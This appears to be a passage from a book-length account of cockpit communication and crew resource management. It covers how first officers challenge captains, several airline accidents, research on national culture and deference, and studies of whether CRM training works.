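The captain's briefing before departure gives the crew their first chance to agree on how to handle disagreement. Shively and colleagues note that a leader can use it to set the tone as well as share information. A captain might say, "If you see something you don't like, tell me straight away. If I don't answer, say it again. If we aren't stable at 1,000 feet, call 'go around' and I'll go around." The last sentence is the most useful because it names a condition that both pilots have accepted in advance. A captain who says only "speak up if you're worried" leaves the first officer to judge when a concern is serious enough to raise.

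Crews also learn to repeat messages back. Some courses teach a simple model of communication in which one person sends a message, and another receives it and gives feedback. When United 173's flight engineer warned about the fuel, the captain could have replied, "You're saying we can't stay up for fifteen minutes," to show the engineer that he had understood.

Pilots use a method called "verbalize, verify, monitor" when one calls out a turn while taxiing so that the other can check it, and they use the same method in flight. Before changing an autopilot setting, a captain who is flying might say, "Descending to 3,000." The first officer looks at the clearance and answers, "I have 4,000." This contradicts the captain, but only in answer to a routine call that invited a check. The method works less well when the captain's mistake is to do nothing, since a captain who has not thought of abandoning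 an approach makes no announcement for anyone to verify.

### Stepped assertion

When a captain continues with something unsafe, the first officer is supposed to become more direct in stages. Suppose a captain is flying an approach at night, 25 knots too fast and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. The aircraft is losing 25 feet a second. The first officer could use these words:

| Step | What the first officer says | Height | Time to the ground |
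|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "I see 165 knots. What speed are you aiming for?" | 1,500 ft | 60 seconds |
| Stated concern | "I'm concerned. We're 25 knots fast and we're not stable. I think we should go around." | 1,000 ft | 40 seconds |
| Warning | "Captain, this is unsafe. Go around now." | 700 ft | 28 seconds |
| Taking control | "I have control. Going around." | 500 ft | 20 seconds |

Pilots remember the steps with mnemonics. In the 1990s Robert Besco, a psychologist and retired airline captain, proposed PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency warning. Another is CUS, for "I'm concerned, I'm uncomfortable, this is a safety issue." Hospitals later adopted both.

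The early steps let a captain correct the mistake without embarrassment, which makes the first officer more willing to begin. But each step takes time. In the example, a first officer needs 40 seconds to go from the question to taking control, and one who first notices the problem at 700 feet has only 28. Trainees therefore learn that they can start at any step. Many airlines also have a two-challenge rule, under which a pilot who gets no proper response to two challenges assumes the other pilot is incapacitated and takes over. The 1971 simulator trials, in which captains feigned incapacity, showed why a fixed rule might help.

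### What the first officer said on Air Florida 90

Trainers often use Air Florida Flight 90 as an example of hinting. While the aircraft waited in the snow, the first officer remarked on the ice hanging from another aeroplane and called de-icing a "losing battle". He was describing a danger without asking for anything. When he later suggested checking the tops of the wings again because they had been waiting a while, the captain answered that they would be leaving in a minute.

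The first officer was flying the take-off. Ice had blocked the probes that fed the engine pressure gauges, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. "That don't seem right, does it?" he asked, and then said, "That's not right." The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty," apparently referring to the airspeed. Within half a minute of his first question, the first officer had said he didn't think it was right, then that maybe it was, and finally that he didn't know.

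His remarks about the snow were closer to hints than those he made on the runway. During the take-off he went from asking a question to flatly contradicting the captain, roughly the second step of the ladder, and then backed down. He never said which instrument was wrong or what he wanted the captain to do. The captain would have been much less likely to mistake "The pressure gauges don't match the other engine instruments. Abort" for a comment about airspeed.

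But he may not have been able to say that. A pilot who notices something odd but hasn't worked out what it means will sound hesitant whether or not he is afraid of the captain. Even so, the NTSB thought he had said enough for the captain to stop.

### How captains and first officers word a correction

In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (1999), Ute Fischer, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Judith Orasanu, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, reported four studies of how to call attention to a problem and get action from a crew member of a different rank, culture or gender. In this line of research, they gave pilots written descriptions of situations, such as a storm ahead on the radar, and asked what they would say to the other pilot.

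When facing a storm, captains tended to give commands, such as "Turn thirty degrees right," while first officers tended to hint, for example by saying that the radar return looked mean. Between these extremes, a pilot could make a suggestion ("Let's go around the weather"), ask a question or state what the crew had to do ("We need to deviate right about now").

Fischer and Orasanu also had pilots rate how well different wordings would work. Both captains and first officers preferred wording that appealed to the crew's shared responsibility over wording that relied on rank, and they rated requests more highly when they came with a reason. A first officer who says "We need to slow down, there's windshear ahead" gives the captain a reason unrelated to rank.

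These are pilots' judgements about what would work, and a written answer carries no risk. A first officer who chooses "We need to deviate" on paper may still say "That looks mean" to an irritable captain. But the ratings suggest that first officers can recognise a clear correction.

### Thirty-seven accidents

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) is the largest official study of unchallenged errors. It re-examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including United 173 and Air Florida 90, in which the Board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures by one crew member to monitor or challenge another's mistake. These 70 failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and 53 of them left uncorrected an error that the Board had named as a cause.

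The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally. Some of this imbalance arose because captains steer the aircraft on the ground and often choose to do the flying in bad weather. The Board therefore removed 22 accidents in which such circumstances might have mattered. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot had been equally likely to be flying, the captain would have been flying in 13 or more of the 15 only about once in 270 times.

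The Board did not claim that first officers' silence explained the imbalance. Captains also make decisions more slowly when they are flying. In Ruffell Smith's simulator flights, captains at the controls took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine than those who had handed over the flying. First officers may therefore have had more mistakes to catch when the captain was flying, as well as more difficulty challenging them.

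Many of the pilots had only just begun flying together. Of the 15 accidents for which the Board had the information, 11 happened on the pilots' first day together, and 7 of 16 (44 percent) happened on their first flight together. Using crew pairings at four airlines in 1993, the Board estimated that 2.8 to 10.5 percent of flights would be a pair's first. The gap fits the simulator finding that familiar crews perform better, although the Board lacked information on the pilots' time together for more than half of the accidents.

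Some errors were much more likely than others to go unchallenged.

| Kind of error | Number made | Number the Board listed as unchallenged | Share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as a missed callout | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Situational awareness, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |

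A first officer can show that the captain missed a checklist item, but whether to abandon an approach is more debatable, and the captain may take the question as an attack on his authority. Knowing when to speak is also difficult. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decision errors were failures to act, which the Board thought especially hard to catch because there is no single moment when the first officer clearly should object. He can keep waiting a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will correct the problem.

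The study can't show how often fear kept people quiet. The Board said it could not determine whether the monitoring pilot had missed an error or had noticed it and said nothing. The study also looked only at accidents, so it did not count challenges that prevented one.

### Was it obedience?

In 2000, the physicist Eugen Tarnow compared first officers to the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. He estimated that excessive obedience might cause as many as a quarter of all aircraft accidents.

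The NTSB's counts can produce a figure of that size. In 19 accidents, a failure to monitor or challenge followed the last error that the Board named as a cause. Over the same period, the Board carried out 75 major investigations of accidents at large US airlines, and 19 out of 75 is about 25 percent. But this treats every unchallenged error as obedience, when a first officer may have missed the error, for example by reading a chart while the captain descended too low. The 19 accidents also had other causes, and in some of them a firm challenge might have come too late. A quarter is therefore a rough upper limit on what obedience could explain in those accidents, not a measurement of it.

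In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) coded more than 14,000 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers, using English transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Somebody in the crew raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents.

This does not mean that junior pilots usually challenge their captains, because the coders counted any mention of a danger, including the captain's own, and treated hints the same as warnings. They also counted remarks made once the accident was unavoidable, such as the United 173 first officer's "We can't make anything" after the fuel had run out. The researchers had no transcripts from uneventful flights, and they checked agreement between coders on only two transcripts.

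Their evidence about how crews responded to concerns is more useful. Captains' concerns tended to get better responses than those of junior crew. Crews raised fewer concerns where responses were poorer, though the quality of responses accounted for only about 4 percent of the difference between accidents. In 82 accidents, the coders found only favourable responses.

Two of the transcripts show different ways a message can fail. On TWA Flight 514, which flew too low, the first officer complained that he hated "the altitude jumping around" and that watching it gave him a headache. This hint was easy to miss, and the captain, who was looking for the ground, did not acknowledge him. On Kalitta Flight 808, which stalled, the flight engineer told the pilots to keep their airspeed up. The captain was looking for a strobe light on the ground and asked where it was. Plainer words might have helped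 on the TWA flight, but the Kalitta engineer was already giving an instruction, and the pilots' attention was elsewhere.

### What crews say about their own silence

Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote, psychologists in Zurich, asked more than 1,700 cockpit and cabin crew at a European airline about times they had noticed a safety problem. *Silence That May Kill* (2012) reported that crew members had spoken up only about half the time. First officers and pursers (the senior flight attendants) stayed silent most often, and captains least often. The main reasons people gave for staying silent were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment and operational pressures.

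The pursers' answers are interesting because a purser is in charge of the cabin crew. Like first officers, pursers are second in command and have to keep working closely with the person they would be correcting. The exact proportion is uncertain because people may misremember such occasions or prefer to blame the situation for their silence.

More recent research concentrates on "psychological safety", a term associated with Amy Edmondson, who studies teams in organisations. In a psychologically safe team, people believe they can ask a question, admit a mistake or disagree without being humiliated or punished, whether or not they are friends. Pollitt and colleagues list psychological safety among the scientific advances that do not always reach CRM courses.

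In *The Persistence of Safety Silence* (2022), Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues found that most of the pilots they surveyed had hesitated to share safety information as first officers or felt silenced after doing so. According to AIN's *ACSF Forum Highlights Good Work Culture* (2022), Kimberly Perkins's research found that 75 percent had hesitated because of the culture in the cockpit and 57 percent had felt silenced after raising a concern. Among first officers, 93 percent sometimes or always felt they had to adapt to the captain's style. According to Psych Safety's online summary of the paper, the survey covered 822 pilots, and two-thirds hesitated between one and ten times a year.

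That frequency matters when reading the larger percentages. A first officer who hesitates ten times in a year of 400 flights does so on one flight in forty. Some of these pilots may also have spoken up a few seconds after hesitating. Still, they hesitate even though the industry has taught pilots to speak up for decades, and one hesitation at the wrong moment could be serious.

### Who needs the training?

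If junior pilots stay quiet because they lack the words, airlines should drill first officers in stepped assertion. The hints in Fischer and Orasanu's research and on TWA 514 support this explanation. But captains, who were once first officers, mostly use commands. Experience may have taught them to be direct, but their rank also changed, and teaching first officers what to say does not change their rank.

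The surveys suggest that the captain's behaviour matters more. Perkins, Ghosh and Hall (2024) found that pilots with less psychological safety were less likely to admit mistakes, share concerns or ask for help. Captains in the 2022 research helped by inviting feedback, using inclusive language and admitting that they could be wrong. If captains' behaviour is the main problem, airlines should concentrate on new captains and on the instructors who check them, since one captain affects every first officer he or she flies with.

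Rank may discourage first officers from speaking up even when the captain behaves well. According to Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, Milanovich, Driskell, Stout and Salas argued in 1998 that the real cause of this silence was a general tendency to give more influence to people of higher status, also seen between officers and enlisted soldiers, rather than macho captains or timid first officers. A friendly captain can therefore be challenged too little without doing anything wrong, as in the earlier case of the approachable captain whose copilot double-checked everything before speaking. Both pilots would need to know about this effect.

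The case for training captains is stronger than that for relying on first officers' courage, but most of the evidence is what pilots report. Perkins (2024), in *Optimizing Risk Mitigation with Advanced Interpersonal Skills Training*, studied a lecture-based course using data from 1,600 pilots at a US airline. Pilots valued interpersonal skills more highly after the course, particularly women and non-white men. These results describe attitudes, and a captain can value listening without doing much of it.

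Neither kind of training helps a first officer who hasn't noticed the error or isn't sure that it is one. In those cases, airlines need clear limits and callouts, such as a fixed height at which the crew must abandon an unstable approach, so that the first officer can announce a number instead of criticising the captain's decision.

In 1994 the NTSB proposed training both pilots at once by having the pilot flying deliberately make a mistake in the simulator for the other to catch. In an ordinary exercise, the pilot flying might make no mistakes, leaving the other nothing to challenge. The Board acknowledged that rehearsing mistakes could teach bad habits, but thought the practice was worth the risk. It also wanted captains to practise both giving and receiving challenges during their annual checks on ordinary flights.

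## Does national culture explain why some crews stay silent?

Much of the research on speaking up is based on American and European crews. As airlines elsewhere bought American courses in the 1990s, researchers began to ask whether a first officer from Seoul or Bogotá finds it harder to contradict a captain than one from Chicago. Those who thought so argued that people learn how to treat a superior long before they learn to fly, and carry the habit into the cockpit. They did not claim that some nations produce worse pilots. If they are right, a course that tells junior pilots to be assertive will work well in some countries and badly in others.

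### Hofstede's dimensions

The idea comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who worked for IBM in Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. He gave the company's employees in many countries long questionnaires about their work and their bosses. Because they all worked for the same company, he took differences between the national averages to reflect culture. Three of his measures matter most in a cockpit:

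- Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society accept and expect unequal power. One question asked how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers.
- Individualism is how far people expect to look after themselves. At the other end of the scale, collectivism, people put the harmony and goals of their group first.
- Uncertainty avoidance is how strongly people prefer rules and plans to ambiguous situations.

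High power distance is the main reason to expect silence, since a first officer may feel that questioning the captain shows disrespect. The other two measures, collectivism and uncertainty avoidance, are harder to link to silence. Collectivists may take readily to teamwork but may also keep quiet to preserve harmony. Pilots high in uncertainty avoidance may make every required callout but struggle with a problem that no procedure covers.

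Helmreich and colleagues saw drawbacks in American culture. American pilots score low on power distance, but also low on uncertainty avoidance, which the researchers thought might partly explain why they often left checklists unfinished. Americans are also highly individualistic, and some cling to the image of the lone pilot braving the elements. CRM seems to need crews who question authority and think as a group, yet many collectivist countries are high in power distance.

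### What the pilots answered

Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt, then a researcher in his group, surveyed more than 15,000 pilots using Hofstede's questions and new ones about flying. Merritt's *Culture in the Cockpit* (2000) compared the answers of about 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries with Hofstede's results.

Pilots in different countries shared some attitudes. No country's average for "I like my job" was below 4.5 on a five-point scale. But Helmreich and colleagues found much larger differences between countries in attitudes to authority, rules and automation.

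| What the questions measured | Among the lowest averages | Among the highest averages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of an autocratic captain whom juniors should not question | Ireland, Denmark, Norway | Morocco, Philippines, Taiwan |
| Belief in written procedures for every situation and in never breaking the organisation's rules | Britain, Ireland, United States | Taiwan, Korea, Philippines |
| Preference for automation and reliance on it | Switzerland, Norway, Sweden | Brazil, Mexico, Korea |

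The first row shows the researchers' measure of power distance, on which Korea ranked sixth highest of 22 countries. The second row shows their own version of uncertainty avoidance, which they used because Hofstede's did not hold up among pilots.

The researchers were surprised by how much attitudes to automation differed between countries. Pilots from high power distance countries liked automation more and were more likely to use it in all circumstances. The researchers suggested that some crews may treat the computer as a high-status colleague whom nobody should question. A first officer who defers to the captain might also defer to the autopilot. But the questionnaire recorded attitudes, and pilots whose airline tells them to use the autopilot whenever possible could give the same answers.

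In their 1999 history, Helmreich's group concluded that CRM "did not export well", because the American courses often clashed with local ideas about authority. In one anecdote, an unnamed instructor at an unnamed airline was delighted when senior captains agreed enthusiastically that junior crew should speak up. Back in the cockpit, the captains were as autocratic as before. They had agreed because the instructor was the senior person in the classroom.

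The researchers based their conclusion about exported courses on their experience with many airlines and gave no before-and-after figures. They also noted that even within the United States, a course that an airline bought from another had less effect than one written for its own pilots, so some of the mismatch was between companies rather than countries.

### Avianca 52

Avianca Flight 052, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, ran out of fuel and crashed near New York's Kennedy Airport on 25 January 1990, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Because of bad weather, controllers had put the aircraft in a holding pattern three times, for a total of about an hour and 17 minutes. According to the accident archive BAAA, the crew reported during the third hold that they could wait only five more minutes, were running out of fuel and could not reach their alternate airport, Boston. They then had to abandon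 their first approach to Kennedy. According to the NTSB, they told the tower "we're running out of fuel" at 21:24, ten minutes before the crash.

The captain told the first officer, Mauricio Klotz, to declare an emergency, but Klotz never used the word on the radio. He acknowledged the controller's heading, said they would try again, and only then mentioned the fuel. When the captain asked whether he had told the controllers, Klotz said he had. A controller later proposed taking the aircraft about 15 miles out before turning it back, and asked whether that was all right for their fuel. Klotz answered, "I guess so," and thanked him.

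The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to manage their fuel and to tell air traffic control they had an emergency. It listed their failure to use an airline dispatch service as a contributing factor. As Albright summarises the report, the Board also faulted the FAA's management of traffic and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. Board member Christopher Hart disagreed that such terms were lacking. In a statement reproduced in US Deadly Events' *Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*, he pointed out that "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and that the pilots had used neither. But at the hearing, Avianca captain Saul Pertuz accused the controllers of "demanding prescribed phrases" at the expense of common sense, according to a press report in the FAA's *New Disclosure Avianca Crash* (2022).

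The Board's statement of cause does not mention Colombian culture, which Helmreich raised as a possible explanation in a later analysis. He suggested that pilots from a high power distance country may have been waiting for clear decisions that their exhausted captain did not make, and may have been unwilling to propose alternatives.

This explanation doesn't fit the facts well. Klotz's captain had given him a clear order, and a very deferential first officer should have passed it on word for word. Klotz may have deferred to the brusque New York controllers instead, and he did tell the captain that one of them was angry. But he was speaking a second language, and he may have believed that "running out of fuel" already meant an emergency. Colombian pilots are also not among the 22 groups on Helmreich's power distance chart.

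### Korean Air 801 and 8509

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps using a beacon that stood on the hill, not at the airport. The captain expected to see the runway and did not properly brief the stepped approach.

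The NTSB attributed the crash to the captain's handling of the approach and to the other two crew members' failure to monitor and cross-check him. It named as contributing factors his fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and the FAA's restriction of a system at Guam that warned controllers about aircraft flying too low. According to FlightGlobal, the Board found problems throughout Korean Air's pilot training and called the Korean regulator's oversight ineffective.

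The first officer of Korean Air Flight 801 spoke up about seven seconds before impact. The NTSB found that he "properly called for a missed approach" and that the captain did not react properly (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). The captain took roughly four seconds to repeat the instruction to go around. The Board considered the first officer's and flight engineer's earlier failure to monitor or challenge the captain a cause of the accident, but it did not attribute that failure to Korean culture.

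Korean Air Cargo Flight 8509, a Boeing 747 freighter, crashed less than a minute after taking off from London Stansted on the night of 22 December 1999, killing all four people on board. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows how steeply an aircraft is banked, had developed a fault on the previous flight, and maintenance at Stansted had not corrected it. The captain turned left and kept rolling the aircraft until its wings were nearly vertical. A warning that the instruments disagreed sounded repeatedly, and the flight engineer called out about the bank.

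Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch concluded in 2003 that the first officer either had not monitored the aircraft's attitude or had not warned the captain about it, but could not tell which. The flight engineer, who ranked below both pilots, did speak. The branch also recommended that Korean Air adapt imported training material to Korean culture. This recommendation is the most direct official reference to culture in the three cases, but it concerns the airline's courses and does not show that deference kept the first officer quiet.

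### Gladwell's argument and its critics

The writer Malcolm Gladwell popularized the cultural explanation in *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, a chapter of his book *Outliers* (2008). He reported that from 1988 to 1998 Korean Air lost 4.79 aircraft per million departures, compared with 0.27 for United, and argued that the airline did not recover until it faced its "cultural legacy". Korean has six levels of address that mark the speakers' relative standing, and Korean speakers often expect the listener to work out what they mean. Gladwell argued that an exhausted captain on a stormy night could not work out what his crew meant.

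Gladwell applied the argument to two remarks on Flight 801. About twenty minutes before the crash, the first officer asked, "Don't you think it rains more? In this area, here?" Gladwell took this as a coded warning that a visual approach without a backup was dangerous. Later the engineer remarked that the weather radar had helped them a lot, which Gladwell read as a second hint.

In 2013 the blog *Ask a Korean!* challenged this reading by comparing the chapter with the NTSB's full transcript. The first officer had already told the captain plainly that conditions at Guam were not good, and the captain had mentioned the rain and talked about steering around it. Gladwell quoted neither remark. In that context, the first officer's question sounds like part of an ordinary conversation about the weather, and the engineer's comment sounds like praise for equipment they were using.

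The dispute is hard to settle from an English transcript. Translation removes the forms of address that show how deferential each speaker was, and a routine Korean question can sound hesitant when translated literally. Gladwell's interpretation of the pilots' thoughts therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The NTSB's finding that the crew failed to challenge the captain does not depend on his interpretation.

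Gladwell also lists seven losses before Guam as background to the airline's crash problem, but hostile action caused three of them. He says that a Soviet fighter shot down one, but omits that another shot down the 747 lost near Sakhalin in 1983 and that a North Korean bomb destroyed the 707 lost over the Andaman Sea in 1987. This doesn't affect the loss rate he gives for 1988 to 1998, which was very high.

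People again offered the cultural explanation after Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777 with a South Korean crew, struck a sea wall at San Francisco in July 2013, killing three people. The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the approach and the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off the automatic control of airspeed. He was a captain learning the aircraft, and the pilot monitoring him was his instructor, so deference to a superior cannot explain the instructor's slow reaction. Reliance on automation is a better explanation, but Asiana's policy encouraged pilots to use automation as fully as possible.

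### From a country's average to one pilot

A national average describes a country's pilots as a group and is a poor guide to the two people in a given cockpit. Suppose pilots in one country average 40 on a 100-point power distance scale and those in another average 25, with a standard deviation of 20 in each. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen pilot from the second country will score higher than a randomly chosen pilot from the first about three times in ten.

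A pilot's score also has to predict what he or she does in flight. In *Culture and Flight Deck Operations* (2002), a review that Boeing commissioned, Hutchins, Holder and Pérez argued that the evidence for this link was weak. They used the term "essentialism" for the approach that grew out of Hofstede's work, which treats culture as a fixed part of a person that shows in everything he or she does. On the alternative, "contextualist" view, also discussed in Mumaw and Holder's *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?* (2002), behaviour depends on the setting as well as the person. A first officer who would never contradict his father may readily contradict a captain if his airline has drilled him to call out deviations.

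Researchers could test the link between national culture and silence by recording how often crews from different countries challenge errors on ordinary flights, then comparing the results with the pilots' questionnaire answers. National rankings cannot replace this test, partly because they differ between sources. Korea ranks second in the list of 19 countries that Gladwell quotes and sixth in Helmreich's chart of 22.

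Differences in accident rates between countries are also hard to attribute to culture. Gladwell cites 1994 Boeing data in which crashes correlated with Hofstede's scores, but Boeing's chief safety engineer presented the correlation very cautiously. High power distance countries are often poorer, so their airlines may also have flown older aircraft with less radar coverage and weaker regulation. Individual accidents do not always fit the pattern either. The captain who took off without clearance at Tenerife came from the Netherlands, a low power distance country, and the crews of United 173 and Air Florida 90 were American.

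Several features of Korean Air could explain its crews' silence without national culture. The captain of Flight 801 had come from the Korean Air Force, and former officers may bring military rank into the cockpit. Under a strict seniority system, a first officer may also fear that offending a captain will hurt his career. Outside auditors found crews reading newspapers in flight and doubted that first officers could land a 747 alone if the captain collapsed. One auditor saw a captain hit a first officer for a mistake. A poorly trained first officer may not recognise an error, and one with poor English may not understand the controller.

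Helmreich's surveys found large differences between airlines. At one, 68 percent of pilots thought management would act on their safety suggestions, while at another 19 percent did. Helmreich's group concluded that no national culture was good or bad for safety, but that some organisations actively discouraged safety efforts.

### What Korean Air's recovery can prove

In April 1999, Delta and Air France suspended their partnerships with Korean Air. The US Army stopped its personnel from flying with the airline, and the FAA downgraded South Korea's safety rating. The following year the airline hired David Greenberg from Delta to run flight operations. He tested every crew member's English and brought in Alteon, a Boeing subsidiary, to run the training in English. Pilots who wanted to stay had to become fluent.

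In 2008 Gladwell called the airline's safety record since 1999 spotless. This is unlikely to be luck. If the airline had made 100,000 departures a year and kept its old loss rate, it would have lost nearly four aircraft on average in eight years, and the chance of losing none would have been about 2 percent.

The recovery shows that Korean pilots could fly as safely as anyone, which counts against any theory in which culture is fixed. It cannot show which change made the difference. Gladwell thought that English freed pilots from the hierarchy built into their own language. Greenberg, whom he quotes, gave more practical reasons. Checklists and radio calls were in English, and two Koreans arguing about what a controller had said needed to have understood him. The use of English, better instruction, the departure of weaker pilots and pressure from partners and regulators would all be expected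 to improve safety, and the airline had no comparison group that experienced only one of them.

### Local courses and mixed crews

Airlines outside the United States increasingly adapted their courses, and Malaysia Airlines made national culture part of its own. One way to adapt a course, suggested by the surveys, is to teach CRM as a set of required actions, which Helmreich and colleagues thought pilots high in uncertainty avoidance, including Koreans, would accept more readily. For example, if an airline sets a fixed height for abandoning an unstable approach, a first officer who calls for it is obeying a rule, so the course does not have to persuade him to be less respectful.

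Adapting a course to national culture is harder when crew members come from different countries. Pierobon (2026, *Cockpit Culture Clash*) describes the 2010 crash of Air India Express Flight 812, which killed 158 of the 166 people on board. The captain was British and the first officer Indian. Investigators described the captain as authoritative and said he ignored the first officer's "submissive concern" about an unstable approach. They thought sociocultural factors had played a role. They also found that the captain had slept for much of the flight, which may have dulled his judgement.

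Avion Express, which supplies aircraft and crews to other airlines, has pilots of about 50 nationalities. It tests their English in interviews and simulator sessions, and tries to put a Spanish speaker in the cockpit when ground staff speak little English. Nathan Johnston, who manages human factors training at Air New Zealand, told Pierobon that few events there had a multicultural element, and that most of those also involved ordinary problems such as poor workload management. The airline's courses therefore concentrate on situational awareness and teamwork.

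Antonio De Marchi, a senior CRM instructor, favours competency-based training for mixed crews because instructors assess observable behaviour instead of cultural norms. An instructor can record whether a first officer called out excess speed without deciding whether nationality made speaking up difficult. Pierobon interviewed people who run or teach such programmes, and none of them compared incident rates between crews trained this way and other crews.

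## Does the training make flying safer?

Reviewers of CRM training usually sort the evidence with a scheme that the American training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick devised for judging any course. It has four levels:

1. Reactions: whether trainees liked the course and found it useful.
2. Learning: whether their knowledge or attitudes changed.
3. Behaviour: whether they act differently at work or in a realistic simulator.
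4. Results: whether the organisation does better, which for an airline means fewer accidents.

A course can succeed at one level and fail at the next. A first officer may enjoy a class on speaking up and remember every step of the challenge ladder, yet still say nothing to an irritable captain. Even if the first officer does speak up, the flight might have landed safely anyway.

### What the reviews found

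*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001), the first large review, covered 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. *Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) added 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) was a meta-analysis, which converted the results of the 16 studies that met its criteria to a common scale and averaged them.

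| Review | Reactions | Learning | Behaviour | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salas and colleagues, 2001 | Positive | Improved | Improved | Could not tell |
| Salas and colleagues, 2006 | Positive | Mixed | Mixed | Could not tell |
| O'Connor and colleagues, 2008 | 4 out of 5 on average | Large effect on attitudes, medium on knowledge | Large effect | Not analysed |

By convention, a large effect is about 0.8 of a standard deviation and a medium one about 0.5. If scores are normally distributed, the average trained pilot scores higher than about 79 percent of untrained pilots when the effect is large, and about 69 percent when it is medium.

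Those are big gains for a short course, and they may be overstated. O'Connor and colleagues' sixteen studies were the ones that reported enough data to calculate effect sizes, and they urged other researchers to do the same. If researchers were also more likely to publish favourable results, the average would exaggerate the training's benefits. The 2006 review was less encouraging, and weaker courses outside aviation can't fully explain this, because the results also varied within single industries.

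### Liking the course and learning from it

High ratings are weak evidence that a course works if people rate everything highly. In a compulsory safety survey, the US Navy asks its aviators whether they agree that their squadron's CRM programme is improving performance and safety. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, analysed 51,570 answers from 2000 to 2008 and found that about 83 percent agreed. But about 85 percent of answers across the whole survey were just as positive, so CRM was rated no better than the average item.

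Changes in the ratings are more informative. In the early 2000s, crews of fighters and other tactical jets, especially senior officers, rated the programme lower than crews of helicopters and large aircraft did. The Navy had begun tailoring the course to tactical jets in 2000, and from 2003 the tactical jet crews' ratings were much closer to those of other crews.

The Navy's aviators also knew a fair amount, averaging 73 percent on a short multiple-choice test with no chance to prepare, although 48 percent missed a question on situational awareness and 48 percent missed one on decision making. In a separate questionnaire, aviators of all ranks favoured open communication and assertive juniors. But they tended to believe that they performed as well in an emergency as on a normal flight, though they recognised that other people did not. Helmreich's group had found similar confidence among airline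 pilots, so this belief seems hard to change through training.

Attitudes matter for safety only if they affect what pilots do. In a study of 163 pilots, attitudes to cockpit management predicted the ratings that check pilots gave the pilots' flying. *Pilot Evaluations of ACRM Programs* (Incalcaterra and Holt, 1999) cites that study and reports a new one at a regional airline in the eastern United States. The airline had trained one of its two comparable turboprop fleets in "advanced" CRM, which turned general principles into set procedures, such as discussing crew coordination in every approach briefing.

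For all but one of the questions on the procedures, at least three-quarters of the trained pilots chose the right answer about two years after the course. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Pilots who liked the training said they used it more, and attitudes explained about 20 percent of the variation in reported use. Pilots' knowledge had no clear link to their attitudes toward the training. Ninety-three percent wanted the airline to extend it to other fleets. However, only 45 percent of the 600 pilots approached returned the survey, and those who liked the training may have been more likely to respond. The pilots were also reporting their own habits, and nobody in this part of the project checked those reports.

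### Watching crews before and after

Researchers who observe crews directly avoid that problem, and most have reported improvement. Cathy Clothier, a doctoral student of Helmreich's, compared observations of airline crews and found that the crews were more effective after CRM seminars and simulator sessions than before. *Does CRM training improve teamwork skills in the cockpit?* (Salas, Fowlkes and colleagues, 1999) describes two studies with 96 naval aviators, in which even very experienced aviators used more teamwork skills after the course. According to O'Connor and colleagues, all five studies of naval aviators' behaviour reported gains immediately after training.

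Many of the studies behind the reviews were small or poorly controlled. The earlier Navy evaluations averaged about 49 participants, most of them from helicopter crews. American Institutes for Research's *Airline Pilots' Perceptions of and Experiences in Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training* found that many evaluations had tiny samples, covered a single airline or offered only anecdotes. The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) quoted Härtel and Härtel's warning that earlier studies of attitude change "lacked randomization or experimental control". Without a control group, researchers can't tell whether a crew did better on its second simulator flight because of the training or because it had become used to the simulator.

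Hörmann, Soll and colleagues (2003), in *ESSAI*, used a control group to deal with this. They tested a one-day course in situational awareness and threat management, both part of CRM, on two-pilot crews from three European companies. All sixteen crews were qualified on the Airbus A319 and A320. Eight took the new course, and eight flew an ordinary LOFT session. The two groups were similar in age, flying hours and previous human factors training.

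Every crew first flew a simulated trip as a baseline. The crews on the new course then worked through an interactive DVD, played a decision game to practise the new strategies, and flew two tailored simulator scenarios followed by a debriefing. After the training, every crew flew another simulated trip.

Two observers scored each crew together at set events, 18 on the first trip and 21 on the last. The events included briefings, the approach and interruptions by disruptive passengers. For situational awareness, the observers recorded whether a crew noticed the important facts, understood them, or thought ahead. For example, a crew might notice a storm near the airport, understand that it could close the runway, and work out how long they could wait. For threat management, the observers rated the crew's actions as ineffective, partly effective or effective.

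The groups scored about the same on the first trip. By the last trip, most crews on the new course had moved from understanding to thinking ahead, while the control crews had not. The course made the clearest difference in the briefing before descent. Both groups improved in threat management, and the extra gain from the new course was too small to distinguish from chance.

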